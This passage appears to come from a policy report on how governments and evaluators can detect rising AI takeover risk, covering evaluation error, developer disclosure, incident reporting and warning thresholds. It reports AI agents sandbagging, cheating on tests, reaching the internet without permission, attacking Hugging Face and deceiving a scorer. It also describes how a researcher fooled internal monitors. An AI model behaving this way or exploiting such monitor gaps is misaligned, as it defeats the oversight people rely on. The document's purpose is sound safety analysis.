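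Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is the most worrying source of growing error in test results, because more capable models are likely to be better at both recognizing tests and failing them convincingly. This is still more a concern about future models than a finding about present ones.

Other errors can make progress look faster than it is. If the advantage of good harnesses really has shrunk since late 2024, scores from a basic harness have risen faster than those of the best agents. Leaked answers can also exaggerate progress, since more solutions to a public test tend to appear online as it gets older.

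AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it attempts to cheat. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. For now, cheating therefore mostly adds noise to the capability trend. This could change if more capable models became harder to catch, because undetected cheating would then make progress look faster than it is.

### Remedies and their limits

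Testing by several teams helps most when the teams work differently. Suppose each of three teams has a 30% chance of missing an ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is under 3%. If they would all miss it for the same reason, such as the model recognizing every test and holding back, the chance is still 30%. When teams disagree about an ability, the highest score that a second team can reproduce without cheating is usually the best guide, because a low score may only mean that a team elicited the ability poorly.

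Evaluators can also fine-tune a model by training it further on worked solutions to similar tasks. A few examples would rarely teach a model a difficult new skill, so a large improvement after brief training suggests that the model already had the ability. Longer training can teach the model the ability, and the score then overstates what the original model could do. Fine-tuning also requires correct solutions, which may not exist for the hardest tasks, and access that many outside evaluators don't have.

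Reading a model's written reasoning can expose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and cheating. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. In a related experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had done so. This result is most encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, which a model would find hard to carry out without writing anything down.

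Simple cheating doesn't require such planning. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. More generally, reasoning text is becoming less reliable as evidence, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

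An evaluation can also produce more text than one person can realistically read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single evaluation of AI research skills that produced almost 13 million tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need some 650 hours to read them. AI assistants can summarize such transcripts, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that using them leaves evaluators a lot of freedom in how to interpret the results, which makes the conclusions harder to reproduce. Their software links each of an AI assistant's labels to the part of the transcript it came from, so a reviewer can check a sample.

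Only the developer knows some of the facts that affect a score. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR introduced an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's written answers made METR more confident that the capability scores and monitoring results were not misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI was updating its answers to a later questionnaire. A developer can say, for example, whether it penalized a model during training for what the model wrote in its reasoning. METR counts OpenAI's decision not to do this as a good sign, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

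Written assurances are useful when a developer knows the answer and has reason to tell the truth. They help little with problems the developer has not noticed, such as a leaked test in its training data or a model that also sandbags in the company's own tests. Each assurance also applies to only one model, so a 2025 answer about GPT-5 is no evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evaluators could measure the error directly on a few models. Once a year, a team could spend several months testing one model with the best tools, a large budget and fine-tuning, then compare the result with the score from ordinary testing. If ordinary testing found half of the true horizon both this year and last, governments could trust the slope of the trend and halve their warning thresholds. If the share had fallen from a half to a quarter, the published trend would have missed a doubling, and thresholds based on it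 would be too high.

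## What governments are able to see

An outside evaluator needs the developer's agreement to fine-tune a closed model, read its reasoning, or spend months testing it. Developers also hold the evidence that would first show a change in takeover risk: test scores from models still in training, logs of agents working on the company's own systems, and records of what those agents did wrong. Governments get some of this evidence, mostly because companies choose to share it.

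### The months before release

Governments usually test a model shortly before its public release. Companies often use new models internally before these tests, so the most capable agents in existence may operate for a while before any official tests them.

Suppose a company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. The internal model's horizon will then be about 1.8 times that of the best public model. METR's latest measurement for public models was 27 hours, so the internal model's would be about 48 hours. If the warning threshold were 40 hours, the internal model would have passed it while every public measurement was still below it. With a six-month gap, the internal model's horizon would be about 86 hours.

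Internal agents could also do more harm than a customer's chatbot, because they may have access to the company's computing cluster and training code, and they help build the company's next models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal OpenAI test.

Delaying a release can widen the gap. *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026) records an MP's question to ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A pause like this keeps the model from outside users, but the company can still use it internally unless it has promised not to.

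### What developers have to hand over

Five arrangements give governments or auditors some view of frontier models.

| Arrangement | What the developer provides | To whom and when | Is internal use covered? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the UK's AISI | Access to models for testing | AISI, before release | Only if the developer agrees | No penalty |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports; access to the model on demand | EU AI Office, mostly by the time of release | Unclear | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible limits on sale |
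| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The public and a state emergency office, at release and at regular intervals | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US framework of June 2026 | Early access to leading models | Federal government, up to 30 days before release | Not public | No published penalty |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Outside audits, internal controls, board oversight | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Internal controls are; details are thin | No penalty, since the accord is voluntary |

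Britain's AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, because it has no legal power to make them share. According to the minister's reply in the UK Parliament record, AISI still tests the world's most capable models before deployment. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes its access as having been under threat.

A committee of MPs reached a similar view in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps, including weak controls on internal use. A company may voluntarily show a friendly tester things that no law would have required. But voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a company has bad news,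 which is when the government most needs access.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the first notice can arrive before the model is finished. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also send the EU AI Office their safety framework and, by the time of release, a report that describes the model's tests and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

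Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask for its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company for refusing access.

It is much less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the next sentence excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. An agent that writes a company's training code could fall under either sentence. The exemption applies least clearly to a model being prepared for customers, because the Code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout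 development. A model that a company builds purely to automate its own research and never sells has the best claim to the exemption, and may also be the most important kind to monitor for takeover risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

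California receives the company's own account and cannot use the law to test a model or inspect agent logs. The penalty is also small for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, which would face a maximum fine of $1 million for a violation in California, compared with $600 million in the EU.

The American federal framework is the hardest to assess. An executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers, what testers are allowed to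 do, or whether anyone examines models before companies use them internally. The access may also be less than voluntary, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a separate accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". By December the accord had deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with control standards and board reviews due in January. Auditors working inside a company could see far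 more than a government tester with a month's access, but that would help governments only if they receive the findings, including those the company dislikes.

Several proposals would go further. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to an evaluation program in the US Energy Department before deployment. In Britain, MPs want statutory access to models, and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government is planning changes to legislation and new arrangements for incident response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which a government could enforce only if it could measure the speed of that improvement inside a company.

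### Duties to report incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of another Commons committee asked the government in a letter dated 4 September which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identified.

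The EU and California both require AI companies to report certain incidents. Under the EU's Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and up to 15 days to report some other kinds of serious harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

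Lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident under the Californian definitions. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack injured nobody. Another part of the definition covers models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls or monitoring, but it requires a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking skill, and their deception was aimed mainly at a scoring program.

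For early warning, the reporting threshold should be lower and should not depend on harm. Governments could require companies to report every case in which an agent leaves its permitted environment or disables a monitor. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report in late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

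Under any such reporting duty, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report. Regulators would need to set a minimum standard of monitoring alongside the duty. Protecting employees who speak up would also help, since they may know about incidents that were never formally logged. SB 53 includes such protections, while the British committee considers those in the UK insufficient.

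### METR's view inside four companies

The broadest outside look at internal models so far came from METR, a private organization with no power to compel access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the models' raw reasoning text. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and about the pace of progress.

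In this exercise, METR found that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not keep it running against a serious effort to remove it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months. At its later estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would have doubled more than twice between March and December, so the finding that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running is now out of date.

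Some of the evidence could only have come from the companies. For instance, METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that the models could not reason at length without writing it down, and the companies said they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. This made METR more confident that monitoring the written reasoning would catch a plot.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to his or her notes and brainstorming. AI agents write down plans that a person can keep in their head, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. This argument weakens as models learn to solve more problems without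 visible reasoning.

In the exercise, METR examined companies at a set time of year, regardless of what they were about to release. This is better for assessing takeover risk than a test tied to a product launch, because it includes models that may never go on sale. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none could veto the final report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, for notice only. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that the need to keep good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

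The largest concession was that any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Suppose 20% of companies have a serious problem, and half of those withdraw after seeing the evaluators' findings while all the others stay. Only 11% of the companies in the published results would then have a serious problem. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. A government could easily fix this by requiring evaluators to announce the participants at the start.

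### What Anthropic removed

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic examined a single company in more depth, but more of the evidence stayed secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR could also publish its top-level conclusions about risk, including the estimate that model progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster.

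Companies have a safety reason for redactions as well as a commercial one. If the redacted pages contain methods that speed up AI research, publishing them could help every other developer move faster and shorten everyone's warning time. But a company would give the same reason for removing something merely embarrassing, and an outside reader cannot tell which is the case. METR helped by publishing a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

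Readers could examine the benchmark estimate but had to take METR's judgment on trust. That judgment could be honest and still wrong. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another competent group might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outsiders can't test this without access to it.

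A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the missing pages. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title that day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the reasons against publishing the report did not justify withholding it from a committee in private.

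Byrne's reasoning is sound, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what rival developers might learn, and a few people could read the report in confidence without revealing anything to them. A parliamentary committee may not be the safest place for the report, but AISI already works with Anthropic on the security of its models and could read it on Parliament's behalf. Congress has a stronger tool, the subpoena, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that it use one on Anthropic.

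Earlier reviews show why a company's public account is a poor substitute for internal information. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. For the August report, METR had the private version and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about how clearly they were below the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of only the public version could not have made that judgment with the same confidence.

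Even with confidential access, auditors would lack the settled standards they normally check claims against, because research on loss of control does not yet have any (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies rarely make standardized claims about risk, and there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop standards if everyone relies on the opaque judgment of a few insiders.

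Giving redactions an expiry date would partly address both concerns. Officials would see the evidence immediately, and everyone else would see it after, say, a year. The field is moving so quickly that much of what could help a competitor in November 2026 would probably be outdated a year later, but researchers could still use it to check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

### Models and developers out of reach

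Agreements cover only the companies that sign them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But the Commission would find it hard to inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and a foreign laboratory that uses its best model only in its own country has little reason to answer the Commission's inquiries.

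Evaluators can at least test the models that foreign developers publish. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement.

Evaluators need no permission to test an open-weight model, face no deadline from the developer and can publish whatever they find. They can fine-tune the model to uncover hidden abilities and examine its internal activity, which developers of closed models seldom allow. They should also test it with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

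All this happens after publication, too late to affect the decision to publish. If a test in March shows that an open-weight model published in January can reliably copy itself, a government can warn people and strengthen defences, but nobody can recall the model, because copies may be on thousands of machines. Tests before publication therefore matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, but there is usually less opportunity to do them.

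Closed models offer some advance notice of what open ones will be able to do. AISI found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so if that lag holds, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. Anyone could then run it without OpenAI's safeguards. AISI's finding rests on two models and a single skill, so it is weak evidence for a date, but the range is good enough for planning, such as deciding how quickly hospitals and power companies need to fix known weaknesses. A government that tested Astra's successor when OpenAI began using it internally, three months before release, would have seven to ten months' notice before an open-weight model matched it.

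The forecast works only while closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. If a foreign laboratory took the lead and published its weights immediately, governments might not learn of a new capability until the model was already public.

### Computing power as a substitute

Computing power is easier to watch from outside than capability. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text:

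C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion such parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. With 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training would take about ten weeks.

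A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for a month. A cluster of that size draws well over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from power companies or satellites. By monitoring computing power, a government can therefore learn who is able to train a frontier model before the model exists, even when developers decline to talk. Computing power also limits how many copies of an agent a company could run at once, which matters if the danger grows with the number of agents working together.

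The United States briefly imposed a duty of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, large computing clusters and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Computing power is a much poorer guide to what a model can do. Training methods improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, well under California's threshold. It would fall below the EU's in a little over two years. Later stages of training can also change a model a great deal with little computing power, as the persuasion experiments with two versions of GPT-4o showed. And METR was confident that faster growth in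 training computing power had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a government that tracked only training computing power would have missed it.

A busy data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model, answering customers or running a hundred thousand research agents. Governments can best use thresholds based on computing power to decide whom to question, but they still need tests and internal records to work out what the answers mean for risk.

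### Staff, independence and secrets

Governments gain little from access unless they have people who can use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

Bot Mutiny puts METR's assessment of Anthropic at about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing six companies twice a year would take seven or eight full-time people. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and could spare that many, but it lacks the right to enter the companies. The American center, with $10 million a year, might struggle to do even this, especially if it also had to run its own tests.

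Short periods of access produce weaker evidence. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model. It based its view mainly on background information and on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described giving a METR team access like an employee's, to close the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand.

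Anthropic's conditions for independence say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting no payment for its assessments, but it does accept free model use and access from developers, and could not do much of this work without them. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose that access. A legal right to access would remove most of that pressure, because the company could no longer choose whether to let evaluators in.

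Governments have conflicts of interest too. The September House of Commons letter also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. The committee chair called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether stepping back from particular decisions could ever be enough. People who understand frontier AI are scarce and companies pay them well, so cases like this will recur. Requiring evaluators and officials to wait before joining a company they have assessed would help, but it would make public jobs harder to fill.

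Evaluators with deep access also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident compromised sensitive information, but treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An organization that held the internal test results of four leading developers would be worth a much more determined attack, by a foreign government or by an AI agent trying to learn how its monitors work. Evaluators can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines and taking only their notes away, though the developer could then see what they had looked at.

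## From a reading to a warning and a response

A test result reduces risk only if someone with authority acts on it. Checking the result, choosing a response and carrying it out all take time, and models keep improving in the meantime. The capability level that triggers a warning therefore has to be well below the level at which the danger begins.

### Where to put the warning line

Suppose evaluators test the leading models every three months. In the worst case, a model passes the warning line the day after a test and nobody finds out until the next one. If a government then needs six months to decide on a response and prepare it, nine months go by between the crossing and the response. With a total delay of *L* months, a doubling time of *d* months and a danger line of *D*, the warning line *T* should be no higher than

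T = D / 2^(L/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Warning line if danger begins at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 28 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 66 hours |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows where the danger line is or whether it can be expressed in hours. For comparison, METR's November reading for public models was up to 27 hours, just under the lower of the two warning lines.

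A government that misjudges the trend can lose much of its warning time. If it sets the line at 66 hours and horizons actually double every 3.6 months, it gets about four and a half months of warning when it needs nine. If it sets the line at 28 hours and horizons double every seven months, the alarm comes about 17 months before the danger, much earlier than necessary. Early alarms cost money and damage credibility, but a late one may leave no time to respond, so the lower line is safer as long as both trends are plausible.

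Shorter delays allow a higher warning line, which means fewer unnecessary alarms. With the faster trend, testing every month would raise the line from 28 hours to about 42. Cutting the time spent deciding and preparing from six months to two would raise it to about 61 hours. Most of the delay comes after the test, so governments have more to gain from planning their responses in advance than from testing more often.

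Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes how earlier versions gave up frequent tests and a fixed safety margin. The policy originally required the company to repeat its comprehensive tests after three months of improvements to a model, and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to run tests when they could have been improving them. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of future progress, because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine the right size. But that uncertainty is a reason to choose a generous buffer, and a published number would let outsiders work out how much warning a company expects to have.

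The same revision relaxed the threshold for self-copying. Previously, a model that reached it automatically needed stronger safeguards. After the revision, such a model needed only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the level it first chose did not justify the stronger safeguards. That decision may well have been correct, but a company that sets a threshold and bears the burden when a model reaches it has an obvious interest in moving it, so someone else should review such changes.

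### Two designs for a warning system

Intelligence agencies watch for signs that a known kind of threat is developing, a method they call indications and warning. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied it to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, distinguish an indicator, which is a type of behaviour that could signal loss of control, from an indication, which is a documented case of it. They chose seven indicators:

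- scheming, or covertly pursuing a misaligned goal
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users and working with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation
- drift, or gradual loss of alignment during deployment.

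The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
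| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that all seven behaviours had already appeared, both in experiments and in real deployments. The scale therefore never had a period at level 0 to use as a baseline for detecting change.

Applying the scale also takes judgment. In AISI's July test, the agent that used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer seems to have shown deception, manipulation and scheming, as well as concealment, in a single incident. That incident would be at level 4 if meeting any one of the level's conditions is enough, but much lower if all of them are required. IST placed the summer's incidents at level 2.

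The scale's main weakness for monitoring takeover risk is that it tracks behaviour rather than capability. If models became able to survive in a network whose defenders were hunting for them, the level would not change until an agent did so and somebody noticed. By level 4, the signs already include measurable harm. The level could even fall while the danger rose, if agents learned to hide their behaviour better.

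*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) models its proposal on bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. Post-crisis rules made individual banks safer and also addressed risks building up across the whole financial system. Mehta thinks AI governance lacks this system-wide part and too often assumes that someone will act once a danger is known. The proposed system, presented in July 2026, covers AI that developers use internally and has a reporting layer and a layer of safety buffers.

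In the reporting layer, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators send standard reports to a government clearinghouse, which ranks them by severity. The clearinghouse assigns each report to one of four working groups, which respectively handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has agreed in advance on its first steps, such as cutting off a model's network access, and refers extreme cases to the National Security Council.

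The buffer layer uses three scores to decide how strict the controls on a model should be. One score estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. If a company connects a model to more of its systems and *R* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the score rises fivefold even though the model has not changed.

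A second score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and their access to the model. With Mehta's provisional weights, 400 hours from a fully independent team would count as 80 if the team could use only the public interface, and as 280 if it could fine-tune the model. This would give developers a reason to grant deeper access. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

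Worse scores would lead to stronger isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. Controls would also tighten when progress sped up across the industry, and could tighten immediately if a model crossed a danger level declared in advance.

| | IST's warning levels | Mehta's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares a change | Analysts; IST has published a reading of its own | A government clearinghouse |
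| On what evidence | Documented behaviour in research and real use | Reports from companies and testers, three scores, and the pace of progress across the industry |
| What follows | Whatever safeguards developers and governments choose | Prepared first steps and stricter controls |
| Power to enforce | None | None during a voluntary pilot; a law is meant to follow |

Mehta's system could warn earlier, because it accepts reports about what models can do, and it is much clearer about what happens next. Its scores need more work. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's highest level, so the scores would stay the same if every leading model became more autonomous at the same pace, even though takeover risk would be growing. Training compute is also a poor guide to capability. The measure of industry-wide progress partly corrects for these problems by including benchmark trends.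 Mehta proposes testing the design in exercises, which should happen before anyone relies on the scores.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in either of two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. This second condition applies only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

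Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms were together equivalent to a ninefold increase in training scale each year, doubling the rate would make them equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The policy distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which would usually have a smaller effect.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also recommended indicators that would give earlier notice of a change.

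Anthropic then revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where AI does much to speed up research but overall progress stays steady because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the trend might continue. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but it leaves a gap for takeover risk, because people could hand over most of the research to AI without changing the overall pace. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

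Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the updated threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists by ai.rud.is, the report rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because the best task-based tests had saturated. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two but a higher true figure was plausible.

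METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. This is technically less than two, but a reader of the public statement would hardly have guessed how close the company was to its line. METR thought the line had plausibly been crossed by 15 July. However, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

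METR's main estimate in November was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two was well inside that margin of error, so a more careful reading of the benchmarks could not have settled whether it had been crossed. When a measurement is this imprecise, a company can find reasons for either answer. A rule could remove some of that freedom by stating the required confidence in advance, for example by counting the threshold as crossed once there is a 25% chance that the true figure is above it.

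Anthropic's filings for its share sale changed quickly that autumn. Zinner traces the changes through three versions:

| Date | What the filing told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

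METR published its assessment between the second and third versions. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report, wrote that the line appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic made its declaration four days later. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, so the public seems to have learned of the most important warning in its safety policy through a document for investors.

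The word "expect" in the policy was useful because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for them will respond late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they can check a test score. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish them, and the filing did not identify the models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

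If Anthropic crossed the line by 15 July, the declaration came almost four months later. At METR's latest doubling time, horizons would have slightly more than doubled during that delay. The delay alone would use up almost half of the nine months in the earlier example.

Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and it has promised to report on its progress. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including protection against theft by the most capable governments, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

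The policy's firmer duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one outside party must review it. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But the day before the declaration, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. It was therefore unclear whether any existing model had met the threshold, even though the company had, and so whether the duty of outside review applied yet. Anthropic could resolve this by treating the declaration as enough to trigger that duty.

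The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. A threshold at 1.5 times the old rate would have served as this kind of warning. Anthropic would probably have crossed it by the summer, and could have started the logging and security work while still arguing about whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1.

### The British letter

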